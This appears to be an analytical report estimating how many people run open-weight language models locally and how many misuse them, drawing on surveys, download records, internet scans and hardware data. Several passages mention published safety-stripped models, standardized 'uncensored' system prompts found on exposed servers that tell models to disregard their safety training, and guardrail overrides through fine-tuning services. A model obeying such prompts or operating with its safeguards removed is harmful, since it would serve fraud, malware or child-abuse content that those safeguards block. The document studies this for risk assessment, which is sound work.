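# How many people run open-weight language models themselves, and how many of them misuse them

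## What it means to run a language model yourself

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word. Most people know these models as online services, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on machines that their companies control. Users send text to those machines over the internet and receive the model's reply. Some developers publish their models as files, which anyone with enough computing power can copy and run without a company in between. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

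Running a language model yourself keeps private documents private and costs nothing beyond hardware and electricity. It also means nobody can notice when a user is writing malware. No company sees this activity or can count it, so it is hard to know how many people run models themselves and how many of them mean harm.

### Weights, downloads and the software that runs them

A developer who publishes a model publishes its weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights capture what the model has learned and so determine how it behaves. The surrounding program code is comparatively short and easy to get, so anyone who has the weights has every part of the model that matters for using it.

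An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, because most developers don't release the training data or code. Outsiders can still run and alter the model without these, but they can't rebuild it from scratch.

People usually get weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models of all kinds. Users often choose a quantized version of a language model, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. This lets the model fit in less memory but usually reduces its quality somewhat. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at half a byte. The user then installs a free program such as Ollama or llama.cpp, which loads the model and lets the user chat with it or connect other software to it. After that, the model works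 without an internet connection.

Few users need to quantize a model themselves, because ready-made versions are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found from Hugging Face's download records that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. That figure includes image and speech models, so it is not the share for language models alone.

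### Four ways to reach a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels by what the developer releases, from nothing to weights, data and code without restrictions. For understanding misuse, who operates the machine matters more. The same DeepSeek model can run on DeepSeek's servers, another company's servers, a machine rented by the hour, or a desktop computer at home.

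| Way of reaching the model | Who can see the prompts | Who can filter them | Who can ban the user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on a hosted service | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider, for everyone |
| Open-weight model on someone else's service | The host | The host | The host, from its own service | The host, from its own service |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The user; the cloud company has no routine view | The user | The cloud company can end the rental | Nobody |
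| Open-weight model on one's own computer | The user | The user | Nobody | Nobody |

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the means to detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers of closed models keep these controls, but the controls may not work well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can sometimes override a closed model's guardrails through the provider's own service for customizing it.

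The second way is easy to miscount. Someone who uses an open-weight model on a company's website is using an open-weight model, but the company can still read and log the text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark, 2026) relied on this kind of access to study 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many closed and open-weight models. The study could sort the traffic by task, which would be impossible for models running in people's homes. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) likewise treats cloud-hosted open models as a possible exception to the rule that open-weight use goes unmonitored. Hosted open-weight use is therefore a poor measure of local use, which means running a model on hardware the user controls.

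Local use includes running a model on a rented server. The prompts go to software that the customer installed, so the cloud company normally has no stream of conversations to filter. The company does know who pays, and it can switch the machine off if it learns of a crime. The renter therefore gives up some anonymity but keeps nearly all the other freedoms of someone running a model at home.

Two weak controls remain over models run on a home computer. Hugging Face and similar sites can take down a model's page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. Developers can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that this achieves much, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit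 ban.

Local use isn't always as private as users suppose, either. The security company UpGuard (2025) scanned the internet in March 2025 and found about 400 llama.cpp servers that their owners had left open to strangers. On 117 of them, anyone could read the latest prompts. Exposed servers are one of the few ways researchers can directly observe what local users do, but they cover only users who set up a server and failed to secure it.

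### "Home-grown" models

A person can train a language model from scratch, as criminals are sometimes said to do, and the price of doing so has fallen sharply. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a small kit by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a chatbot in four hours on about $100 of rented computing. The chatbot can hold an almost coherent conversation. By January 2026, matching GPT-2 on a standard set of tests took about three hours and $73 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019.

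GPT-2 is far less capable than any model that would help with a serious crime, however, and more capable models cost much more to train. The American start-up Arcee AI set out to train a competitive open-weight model in 2025. According to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, the company spent $20 million over six months on four models, including salaries and data. That is more than a quarter of a million times the cost of Karpathy's $73 run. The Decoder reports that the largest model took 33 days to train on 2,048 specialized chips, and that the $20 million was about half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

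A capable "home-grown" model is almost certainly an altered copy of someone else's. Its maker may have fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on chosen examples), merged it with another model, or quantized it. These copies can be altered in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, of which 18 came directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. The study doesn't measure what fraction of capable models were trained from scratch, so the claim that nearly all are copies rests mainly on the cost of that training.

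This simplifies the counting, because people with "home-grown" models are local users of open-weight models like any others, and they start from abilities that some well-funded developer has already released. But the number of people who can alter a model is a bad guide to the number who can use an altered one. Developers train most models to decline harmful requests. Tse and colleagues observe that a skilled team can remove those safeguards once and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

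### Serious harm and broken rules

Misuse means use intended to commit or prepare serious harm or crime. Examples include writing the messages for a romance fraud, developing malware, seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon, and producing sexual material about children.

Much other activity only breaks a provider's rules. Sexual role-play, for example, in which an adult and a chatbot write an erotic story about adult characters, is lawful in many countries, but some hosted services forbid it. People who want this have a good reason to prefer a model at home, or a safety-stripped one, which no longer declines requests. Anyone who treats every attempt to escape a provider's filter as a sign of criminal intent will therefore overcount criminals, most of all among local users.

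The definition of misuse alone can change the measured rate more than twentyfold, as data from the exposed servers UpGuard studied show. Most of the servers held nothing of interest: fifty displayed a stock test question about the uncertainty principle and forty-four displayed no prompt at all. The three with the longest prompts were running erotic role-play. UpGuard watched two of these for 24 hours and collected 952 distinct messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved children, described as aged 7 to 12. UpGuard left open whether fictional text of this sort is illegal, but it belongs with serious harm on any reasonable reading. The misuse rate on the two servers is 100% if all 108 scenarios count and a little under 5% if only these five do. Two badly secured servers can't support an estimate for local users at large.

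The far larger OpenRouter data is easy to misread in the same way. Role-play made up 52% of the tokens that went to open models, but it includes adventure games and other harmless fiction, so that share can't all be counted as adult content, let alone misuse. The figure also measures tokens rather than people, and a few users who write long stories can outweigh many who ask one question each. One scenario on UpGuard's servers ran to 150 messages in a day.

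A count of misuse can also be too low. Erotic fiction is easy to recognize in a log, but a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary business letter, and malware can look like ordinary programming. A count that includes only unmistakably criminal use will miss some of the serious cases. Counting erotic fiction separately from criminal use removes the larger and more predictable error, which is overcounting, but it does not fix the undercount.

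### From one question to four quantities

Nobody can look up the number of people who misuse local models, or the damage they do, but the question breaks into parts that are easier to handle:

*harm from local misuse = model users × uptake × share who misuse × average harm per misuser*

Multiplying the first three terms gives a number of people. The fourth converts that number into an amount of harm, which is necessary because a thousand clumsy spammers may do less damage than one competent ransomware developer.

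We have the best data on the number of people who use models, because companies count their accounts and people report in surveys what they use. Some problems remain, such as one person having several accounts, but they are small compared with the ones discussed below.

Uptake is the share of a stated population that uses models locally in a stated period. The population and period both matter, because the share of programmers who have ever run a model locally could easily be a hundred times the share of adults who did so last week. The evidence is indirect and comes from downloads, surveys of particular groups, and scans for exposed servers. Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy at best. They counted each user only once per day, but still had to correct for automatic software that repeatedly downloads old models without really using them.

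There are no good data on what share of local users misuse their models. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring abuse on comparable hosted services and inferring from it what may be happening with downloaded models. This requires a selection factor, which is how many times more likely a local user is to misuse a model than a user of hosted services. The factor might be close to one if people choose local models for privacy and cost, or very large if they switch because a provider has banned them.

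Harm per misuser is even harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks, and this is true of hosted services too. Adding up the harm done by all misusers would also overstate the harm caused by releasing open-weight models, because some of these people would have done the same damage with a search engine or a hosted chatbot. The harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do is its marginal risk. Calculating it requires subtracting the harm that would have occurred without the release, which nobody observes.

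People who have thought about local misuse tend to start from one of two intuitions. The first is that hardly anyone will bother, because hosted services are easier to use and generally more capable, and criminals value convenience too. The largest open-weight models present greater obstacles because, as Tse and colleagues note, running and altering them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The second intuition is that the few who bother are the ones who matter. Someone who goes to the trouble of leaving a monitored service may have a reason to avoid monitoring, and patience and technical skill make an offender more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reflects both intuitions. It says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

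Both claims can be right, because the first is about uptake and the second is about the selection factor and the harm each person does. Suppose, for illustration, that one model user in fifty ran models locally and the rest used only hosted services. Local misusers would outnumber hosted ones only if the selection factor were above 49. With a much smaller factor, they could still cause most of the harm if each did far more than a hosted misuser.

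## Counting the people who run models locally

The available figures on local use count survey respondents, file downloads, tokens processed on a company's machines, or computers that responded to a scan. To estimate uptake, we have to convert these counts into a number of people who run models themselves, and most of the uncertainty comes from that conversion.

### Surveys of the public

The Pew Research Center regularly surveys adults in the United States about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 people in February 2026. About 49% use chatbots, and roughly half of those do so at least once a day. ChatGPT is by far the most common, used by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%). All seven are hosted services, and none of the published questions is about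 running a model on one's own computer. The survey therefore measures how many American adults use chatbots, but not how many of them run models locally.

Adding such a question would help less than one might expect, mainly because some people would answer it wrongly. The sampling error would be tolerable. If 1% of adults ran models locally, about 51 of Pew's respondents would be among them, and the estimate would usually be within about a third of a percentage point of the truth. But many phones and laptops now come with small built-in models that summarize messages on the device. Someone who uses one could honestly answer that they run AI on their own hardware, without having chosen an open-weight model. Others may assume that a chatbot runs on their phone because they opened it there. If one respondent in a hundred said yes for reasons like these, the estimate would double from 1% to 2%.

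Concern about privacy is a poor guide to how many people run local models. Pew found that 54% of people who don't use chatbots gave worry about their personal information as a major reason, and a local model would address that worry. But 60% of the same group gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 29% said they didn't know how to use a chatbot, which makes them unlikely to install a program like Ollama.

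### Surveys of developers

Software developers are easier to question, since many of them know what Ollama is. The most useful figure comes from Stack Overflow (2025), an annual survey of users of a question-and-answer website for programmers. It asked people who use or build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) which of 19 tools they had used for this in the past year. Ollama came first, with 51.1% of 3,758 respondents.

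That is about 1,920 people. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives the full sample as more than 49,000. Most of them did not answer this question, so the result doesn't show that half of developers run models at home. The share of Ollama users depends heavily on whether one divides by the people who answered or by the full sample.

| Group | People | Ollama users as a share |
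|---|---|---|
| Answered the question that listed Ollama | 3,758 | 51% |
| Agent users who answered a question about ready-made agents | 8,323 | 23% |
| Answered whether they use agents at all | 31,877 | 6% |
| Everyone in the survey | About 49,000 | 4% |

The 51% is probably too high even for agent users. The published answers include no "none of these", so people who had used none of the tools most likely skipped the question. Stack Overflow also asked agent users about ready-made products such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and 8,323 answered. More than 4,500 agent users were therefore still taking the survey but ticked nothing on the list that included Ollama. Counting them as non-users lowers the share to 23%.

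The 4% is too low for the sample as a whole. It counts everyone who didn't answer the question as a non-user, including the third of respondents who had given up or skipped ahead before the questions about agents. It also leaves out anyone who runs Ollama but not for agents, and many people want it for a private chatbot or for help with code.

A better estimate requires a guess about how many developers who don't use agents use Ollama. Agent users made up 31% of the people who answered the question about agent use. If 23% of them used Ollama and nobody else did, the share among all developers would be 7%. If the other developers were a quarter as likely to use it, the share would be 11%, and if they were equally likely, it would be 23%. The first and last cases are unlikely, so about 11% is a reasonable reading of the 2025 data, although the factor of a quarter is a judgement that no survey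 question directly supports.

Several biases remain, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that they aren't a random sample. People who volunteer for a long survey about programming tools probably try more tools than their colleagues do, which would push the estimate up. The question also covered the whole past year, so the estimate includes people who installed Ollama, tried one model and never opened it again. Two other gaps would push it down. The list left out llama.cpp and the desktop program LM Studio, and an English-language website reaches few developers in China, where open-weight models are especially popular.

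The figure is also more than a year old. Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses for the next edition, but its headline results concern hosted services and don't update the Ollama figure. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level as the leading model providers, and Google is a distant third. The share of respondents who used agents daily at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

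Most of the newcomers seem to have come for hosted products, so scaling up the number of Ollama users in proportion would probably give too high a count. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, weighted to resemble developers worldwide. Between January and the summer of 2026, the share who used Anthropic's Claude Code at work rose from 18% to 39%.

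The JetBrains survey finds that 90% of developers use "local agents" or "remote cloud agents" every week, but "local" describes where the agent program runs, not the model. Claude Code, for example, can run on a developer's laptop and send every request to a model on Anthropic's servers. OpenCode, an open-source agent that 7% of the developers used, works with both hosted and local models, so its users can't all be counted as running models locally.

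Surveys with questions specifically about open models produce much higher numbers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Open models were used by 79% of them and closed models by 71%, and half used both. Among those using open models, 51% had them in production, in software that people rely on. That is 40% of everyone surveyed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the survey with SlashData and describes the sample as more than 950 developers. That figure matches the 954 professionals in SlashData's breakdown by company size.

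We can't use the 79% as an estimate of local use, because it includes people who use open-weight models through a hosting company. Some respondents clearly run their own models, since their most common complaints include deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, which a hosting company would handle. But we can't tell from these complaints what fraction do. The respondents are also far from typical, because people who build AI into their products have more reason than other programmers to try every kind of model.

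Estimates vary a good deal with the sample, even among people who build with AI. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), from the American investment firm Amplify Partners, found that nearly half of respondents used open-weight models, and almost all of those used closed ones too. In SlashData's survey from the same year, 29% of developers used open models exclusively. A gap this large suggests that at least one of the surveys does not represent developers in general. Geography may explain part of it. SlashData found that 89% of developers in Greater China and East Asia used open models, and Amplify's survey probably reached few developers there.

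### Downloads

Automated downloads inflate download counts, so the counts don't directly measure how many people run models, even though everyone who runs one must obtain a copy. A company may test its program automatically whenever a programmer changes something, and each test may download the model again. Fifty such tests a day would produce more than 18,000 downloads a year. Counting each user at most once per day, as Longpre and colleagues did with Hugging Face's records, would reduce this to 365, but that would still count one user 365 times. Rented servers also inflate the counts, because many start with an empty disk and download the model every time they switch on.

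One download can also serve thousands of people. A hosting company needs only one copy of DeepSeek to offer it to a hundred thousand customers, all of whom are hosted users. A bank might download a model once and let 5,000 employees use it. The bank runs the model locally, but it can read what its employees write, so counting them all as local users would greatly overstate the number of people whom nobody can monitor, such as those running a model at home.

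Some local users don't appear in Hugging Face's records because Ollama distributes models through its own library and people can copy the files from one computer to another. Download counts can therefore overstate or understate the number of local users, and nobody has measured downloads per local user well enough to correct for these errors.

Counts of altered models have a similar weakness. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), Hugging Face recently counted more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Making and publishing an altered model takes more commitment than downloading one, but a single enthusiast can upload dozens, and most people who run models never publish any. The count is therefore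 good evidence that the community of model makers is busy, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many people use their models.

### Token shares on hosted services

The most striking recent figures come from companies whose gateways pass requests on to models. One is Vercel, which provides hosting and tools for web developers. Constellation Research reports that open-weight models accounted for 11% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026, 29% in June and a record 62% on 22 August. Like the OpenRouter data that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, these figures cover hosted open-weight use, so they don't count people who run models at home.

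Token shares are a weak measure even of how many customers use open-weight models. In June, when these models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production. A few heavy users can change the total a lot, and quickly. Teams that made more than 10 million requests a month used 35 different models on average, so switching some of their work to a cheaper one is routine. Nothing in the data suggests that the number of people running models themselves rose nearly sixfold between April and August.

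Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use, but that figure is uncertain because nobody can count the tokens produced on private machines. Any estimate of total use either omits those tokens or includes a guess at their number.

Growth in hosted open-weight use might hold back local use. In June, open-weight models produced 29% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for less than 4% of customers' spending, so a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much, or more. A developer who once considered buying a powerful computer to avoid high bills can now get much of the saving by switching to a cheap hosted model. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running the models themselves, because a hosting company deals with the hardware. People who want privacy or freedom from a provider's rules still have a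 reason to run models locally.

### Scans of the internet

Researchers can also look for the machines that run models. Companies such as Censys and Shodan send messages to addresses across the public internet and record the responses. A computer that runs Ollama and accepts outside connections responds in a recognizable way.

Ollama, a program for running models locally, doesn't accept connections from other computers by default. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, it normally listens only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so a scanner elsewhere on the internet gets no answer. The owner has to change a setting to open it up, for example to use the model from another device. Most home routers also block uninvited connections, so even after that change, the model is often reachable only from within the household. A scan therefore misses nearly everyone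 who keeps the default settings, including anyone taking care to stay hidden.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys on the largest published scan. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. A host is a machine as it appears from outside its network. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than a hundred times each and accounted for 76% of the 7.23 million sightings.

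The total of 175,108 hosts is much higher than the number exposed at any one time. The scanners averaged about 25,000 sightings a day. If they recorded each host about once a day, which fits the roughly 240 sightings of the average persistent host, then about that many machines were visible on a typical day. The total also probably counts some computers more than once, because home internet connections often change address.

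Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found a similar number, 21,100 hosts, in a separate one-day count in September 2025, but its results suggest that this number is still too high. More than half of the hosts were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of those appeared to offer 49 or more services. Ordinary computers rarely offer that many, but honeypots (decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers) do. After Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained. It then put two harmless questions to the models on these hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one.

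Counts from other scans vary widely with the method used. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article, reports that a Shodan search found more than 25,000 exposed hosts in April 2026, up from 1,139 in a Shodan search by the security group Cisco Talos in September 2025. The article attributes part of the rise to improvements in Shodan's ability to recognize Ollama. Those improvements may explain most of it, because Censys found 21,100 hosts in September 2025. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, reports a much higher estimate of about 300,000 exposed servers by the security company Cyera. A single scan's count of exposed machines is hard to interpret without knowing how long the scan lasted and whether it removed decoys.

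Exposed machines also differ from those of ordinary local users. Large cloud companies host about a third of the machines in the SentinelLABS scan, and by one classification another third are on telephone and home internet networks. Cheap rented servers tended to stay available, while machines on home networks held more models but were less often running one. This fits hobbyists who collect models and use them occasionally. The average number of models per host rose from three to four during the scan, so even a perfect count of downloads would have to be divided by at least three or four to get the number of machines.

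In its scan, SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870 of the total, with standardized "uncensored" system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation, and these told the model to disregard its safety training. The true number of hosts running models without restrictions is higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that the machines exposed, and an owner who installs a safety-stripped model needs no such prompt. The operators of the 201 hosts are not necessarily criminals, since the same instruction suits someone writing lawful erotica. The count therefore can't provide a rate of misuse, but it shows that some local users deliberately remove restrictions, using the same ready-made prompts.

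### What Ollama reports about its users

A software maker can sometimes count installations that a scan would miss. In July 2026, Ollama (2026) announced that it was serving 8.9 million developers. *Ollama raises $65M for its open-model AI platform* (Dina, 2026) gives the number as nearly 9 million, but this repeats the company's claim and isn't an independent count.

Far more people run models locally than any scan would suggest. The 10,600 to 25,000 machines visible on a typical day amount to only one to three for every thousand developers who use Ollama. A low share is expected because Ollama isn't visible to outsiders by default, so nobody can estimate the number of local users from a scan without already knowing what fraction of them expose their machines.

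The 8.9 million figure may overstate how many people run models locally. A company that is raising money has a reason to choose a generous measure, and "serving" a developer could mean that someone has an account, downloaded the program at some point, or used it last month. These counts can differ severalfold for free software that many people try once. If the company counts machines, one person with a laptop, a desktop and a rented server may count three times. Ollama now also offers hosted models, so some of its users may never run a model themselves.

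The figure also leaves out people who use only LM Studio, llama.cpp or another program for running models. It is unclear how many people this omits, because many enthusiasts use several programs and llama.cpp doesn't require registration. A team that shares one Ollama server might count once.

Ollama's figure of 8.9 million users is at least compatible with the developer survey. There are perhaps 30 to 50 million software developers in the world, depending on who counts as one. If all 8.9 million users were different developers, they would make up 18% to 30% of all developers. The Stack Overflow data suggested that use in the past year was about 11%, or 23% on a high reading. The two sources would agree if around half of Ollama's reported users were duplicates, hobbyists, people who had stopped using it or people who used only its hosted models. That seems plausible for a free program, though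 nothing published confirms it.

### A range for uptake

The main figures are below, with the direction in which each would mislead someone who took it for a measure of local use.

| Evidence | Figure | Population | Bias as a measure of local use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 49% use chatbots | 5,119 US adults | Far too high; covers any chatbot and names only hosted ones |
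| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 51% used Ollama in the past year | 3,758 people who use or build agents | Too high for developers in general |
| The same answers over the full sample | 4% | About 49,000 survey respondents | Probably too low; most people didn't answer the question |
| SlashData, May 2026 | 79% use open models | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications | Too high; includes hosted open-weight use |
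| Constellation Research, mid-2026 | More than 151,000 models derived from Qwen | Models on Hugging Face | Unclear; counts models, and most users publish none |
| Constellation Research, August 2026 | 62% of tokens on one day | Traffic through Vercel's gateway | No direct bearing; all of it is hosted |
| SentinelLABS, 293 days | 175,108 hosts, about 23,000 persistent | Exposed machines running Ollama | Far too low; private machines don't reply |
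| Ollama, July 2026 | 8.9 million | Developers the company says it serves | Probably too high for Ollama alone; leaves out other programs |

A defensible estimate is that 5% to 25% of software developers ran an open-weight model locally at least once in the past year, and the best single guess is about 10%. The lower end is close to the 4% and 6% that result from counting almost every missing answer as a no. The share could be much lower only if Stack Overflow's respondents were far more interested in local models than other developers are. The upper end is slightly above the 23% that results if developers who don't use agents run Ollama as often as those who do. It is also within the 18% to 30% that Ollama's own number would imply if it included no duplicates or lapsed users.

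Estimating the share of all language model users who run models locally requires assumptions about how many local users aren't developers and how many people use language models in total. Five per cent of 30 million developers is 1.5 million people, and 25% of 50 million is 12.5 million. Other local users include people who write fiction with a model or want to keep their documents private. No survey counts them, but assuming there are between half a million and 7.5 million gives a total of 2 million to 20 million local users worldwide. If a billion people use language models, which is a round and probably low figure, between 0.2% and 2% of them run one locally over a year. The best guess is about 0.7%, assuming about 4.4 million developers and half as many others.

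The one-in-fifty figure used earlier to illustrate the selection factor is therefore at the top of the range. Uptake could be even higher if local models have spread widely among people who don't write software, or in China, where Stack Overflow and Pew have little reach. It could be lower if most people who try a local model soon return to a hosted one.

The number of people who run a local model in a given week must be smaller than the number who do so in a year, but there is little evidence on how much smaller. Even among developers who used agents at work in 2025, a quarter used them only once a month or less. Local models probably have a larger share of occasional users, because trying one is free and many people who try one already use a more capable hosted service. If between a quarter and a half of the year's users were active in a typical week, between 0.05% and 1% of all model users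 would run a local model that week.

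## Hardware, effort and quality: who can run a capable model at home

Memory is the main limit on which models a person can run at home. A program like Ollama reads the model's parameters again for every token it generates, so it must keep them in fast memory. On a gaming computer that means the graphics card's own memory, usually 8 to 16 GB. Many other home computers have no separate graphics card and must use their ordinary memory.

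### How much memory a model needs

A simple rule gives the amount:

*gigabytes needed = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working space*

Home users often pick a version quantized to 4 bits. At that precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up the 4 GB given earlier, and one with 27 billion takes up about 14 GB, not counting working space. The largest open-weight models are far bigger. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) gives 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. At 4 bits, their parameters alone would fill about 377 GB and 1.4 TB.

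Most of the working space goes to a cache, which holds the model's record of the conversation so far and grows with every token. The research group Epoch AI calculated the memory needed to run a 27-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card. The parameters take 14.6 GB, because real 4-bit files average slightly more than half a byte per parameter. A cache for about 8,000 tokens adds 7.1 GB and the supporting software adds 2.1 GB, for a total of 23.8 GB, which just fits. The same method gives a limit of about 40 billion parameters for a 32 GB card. Smaller models need a smaller cache, so an 8-billion-parameter model can run on an 8 GB card.

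Long answers lower these limits. Many recent models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI noted in 2025 that some averaged 20,000 tokens. Caching that many tokens would take about 16 GB, bringing the 27-billion-parameter model's total to nearly 33 GB, too much even for the larger card. Software can compress the cache, and people do run models of this size on 24 GB cards, but a model that loads may still run out of memory during a long task.

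Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into groups ("experts") and use only a few groups for each token. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes one such model, Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The computer must still hold all 26 billion in memory, because the next token may need different experts, and fetching them from a disk each time would be very slow. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fills about 13 GB, but the computer reads only about 1.5 GB for each token, so the model can write about 200 tokens a second on two older gaming cards.

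Someone with too little graphics memory can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory or use fewer bits per parameter. Epoch AI expects the first option to reduce speed significantly and the second to reduce quality significantly. Bonsai 2, a version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 compressed to 7.2 GB, uses about 2 bits per parameter. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, reports that it fits on a 12 GB card and generates text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. On one part of Bartlett's test, however, it got 12 of 47 items right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. This was a small test by one person, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation.

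### What people own

The best public data on graphics memory come from Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its online shop for computer games. BottleneckPC's *Steam Hardware Survey August 2026* (2026) reports that 26.9% of machines had 16 GB of graphics memory, 25.7% had 8 GB and 13.0% had 12 GB. Only 5.4% had 24 GB and 1.3% had 32 GB. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) calculates from the July survey that 36% of users had at least 16 GB and 47% had 8 GB or less.

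These figures give a rough share of Steam machines that can run each size of model on the graphics card alone.

| Model | Size of the parameters | Graphics memory for ordinary use | Share of Steam machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 8 GB | About 78% |
| 27 billion, about 2 bits, with a loss of quality | 7 GB | 12 GB | About 49% |
| 27 billion, 4 bits | 14 GB | 24 GB | 7% to 10% |
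| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 377 GB | More than 377 GB | Practically none |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | More than 1,400 GB | Practically none |

The 7% is the sum of the August shares for 24 GB and 32 GB. The 10% is the July share of all machines above 16 GB, including a few with less than 24 GB. GLM-5.2 would need twelve 32 GB cards for its parameters alone, and Kimi K3 would need forty-four.

Steam's figures probably overstate how many people own a graphics card with 16 GB. HotHardware suspects that the count includes many machines without a separate card, whose graphics chip borrows from the computer's ordinary memory. The figures for individual cards support this. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports that the most popular card sold only with 16 GB was in 1.78% of machines in July. The 16 GB share also rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to 25.9%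 in July 2026, very fast for hardware that people keep for years. Some of that rise came from a change in measurement. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that Valve fixed errors in how Steam detected graphics memory, and began to count only the largest card in machines with several.

This error matters less for language models than for games, because a machine with shared memory can run a model too. Apple's laptops work this way, and Piotr Migdał, a developer, has used one to run a 27-billion-parameter model. But shared memory also has to hold the operating system and every open program, so 16 GB of it leaves less room for a model than 16 GB on a card. The most common card may be a better guide to what a typical gamer owns. According to *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026), in November 2026 that was the RTX 5070, which narrowly overtook the five-year-old RTX 3060. Both have 12 GB, enough for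 a model of about 14 billion parameters at 4 bits.

Gamers have better graphics cards than most computer owners, and many chatbot users have only a phone, so the percentages in the table are too high for the public. But Valve reported 132 million monthly Steam users for 2021. If that number is about the same today, roughly 100 million of them have a computer that could run an 8-billion-parameter model, and 9 to 13 million have one that could run a 27-billion-parameter model. The earlier best guess for local users was around 7 million, or about 0.7% of a billion people. A lack of hardware therefore can't explain why so few people run small models, though it may well explain why few run the better ones.

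### How good a home model is

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the best models of any kind. It took the best small open-weight models and the best models overall on four measures, fitted a line to each group's scores over time, and calculated the average distance between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on an index of several tests, just over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a measure based on which answers people prefer. Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, *Open-weight models*, has no newer estimate for consumer cards. For the largest open-weight models, which almost nobody can run at home, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

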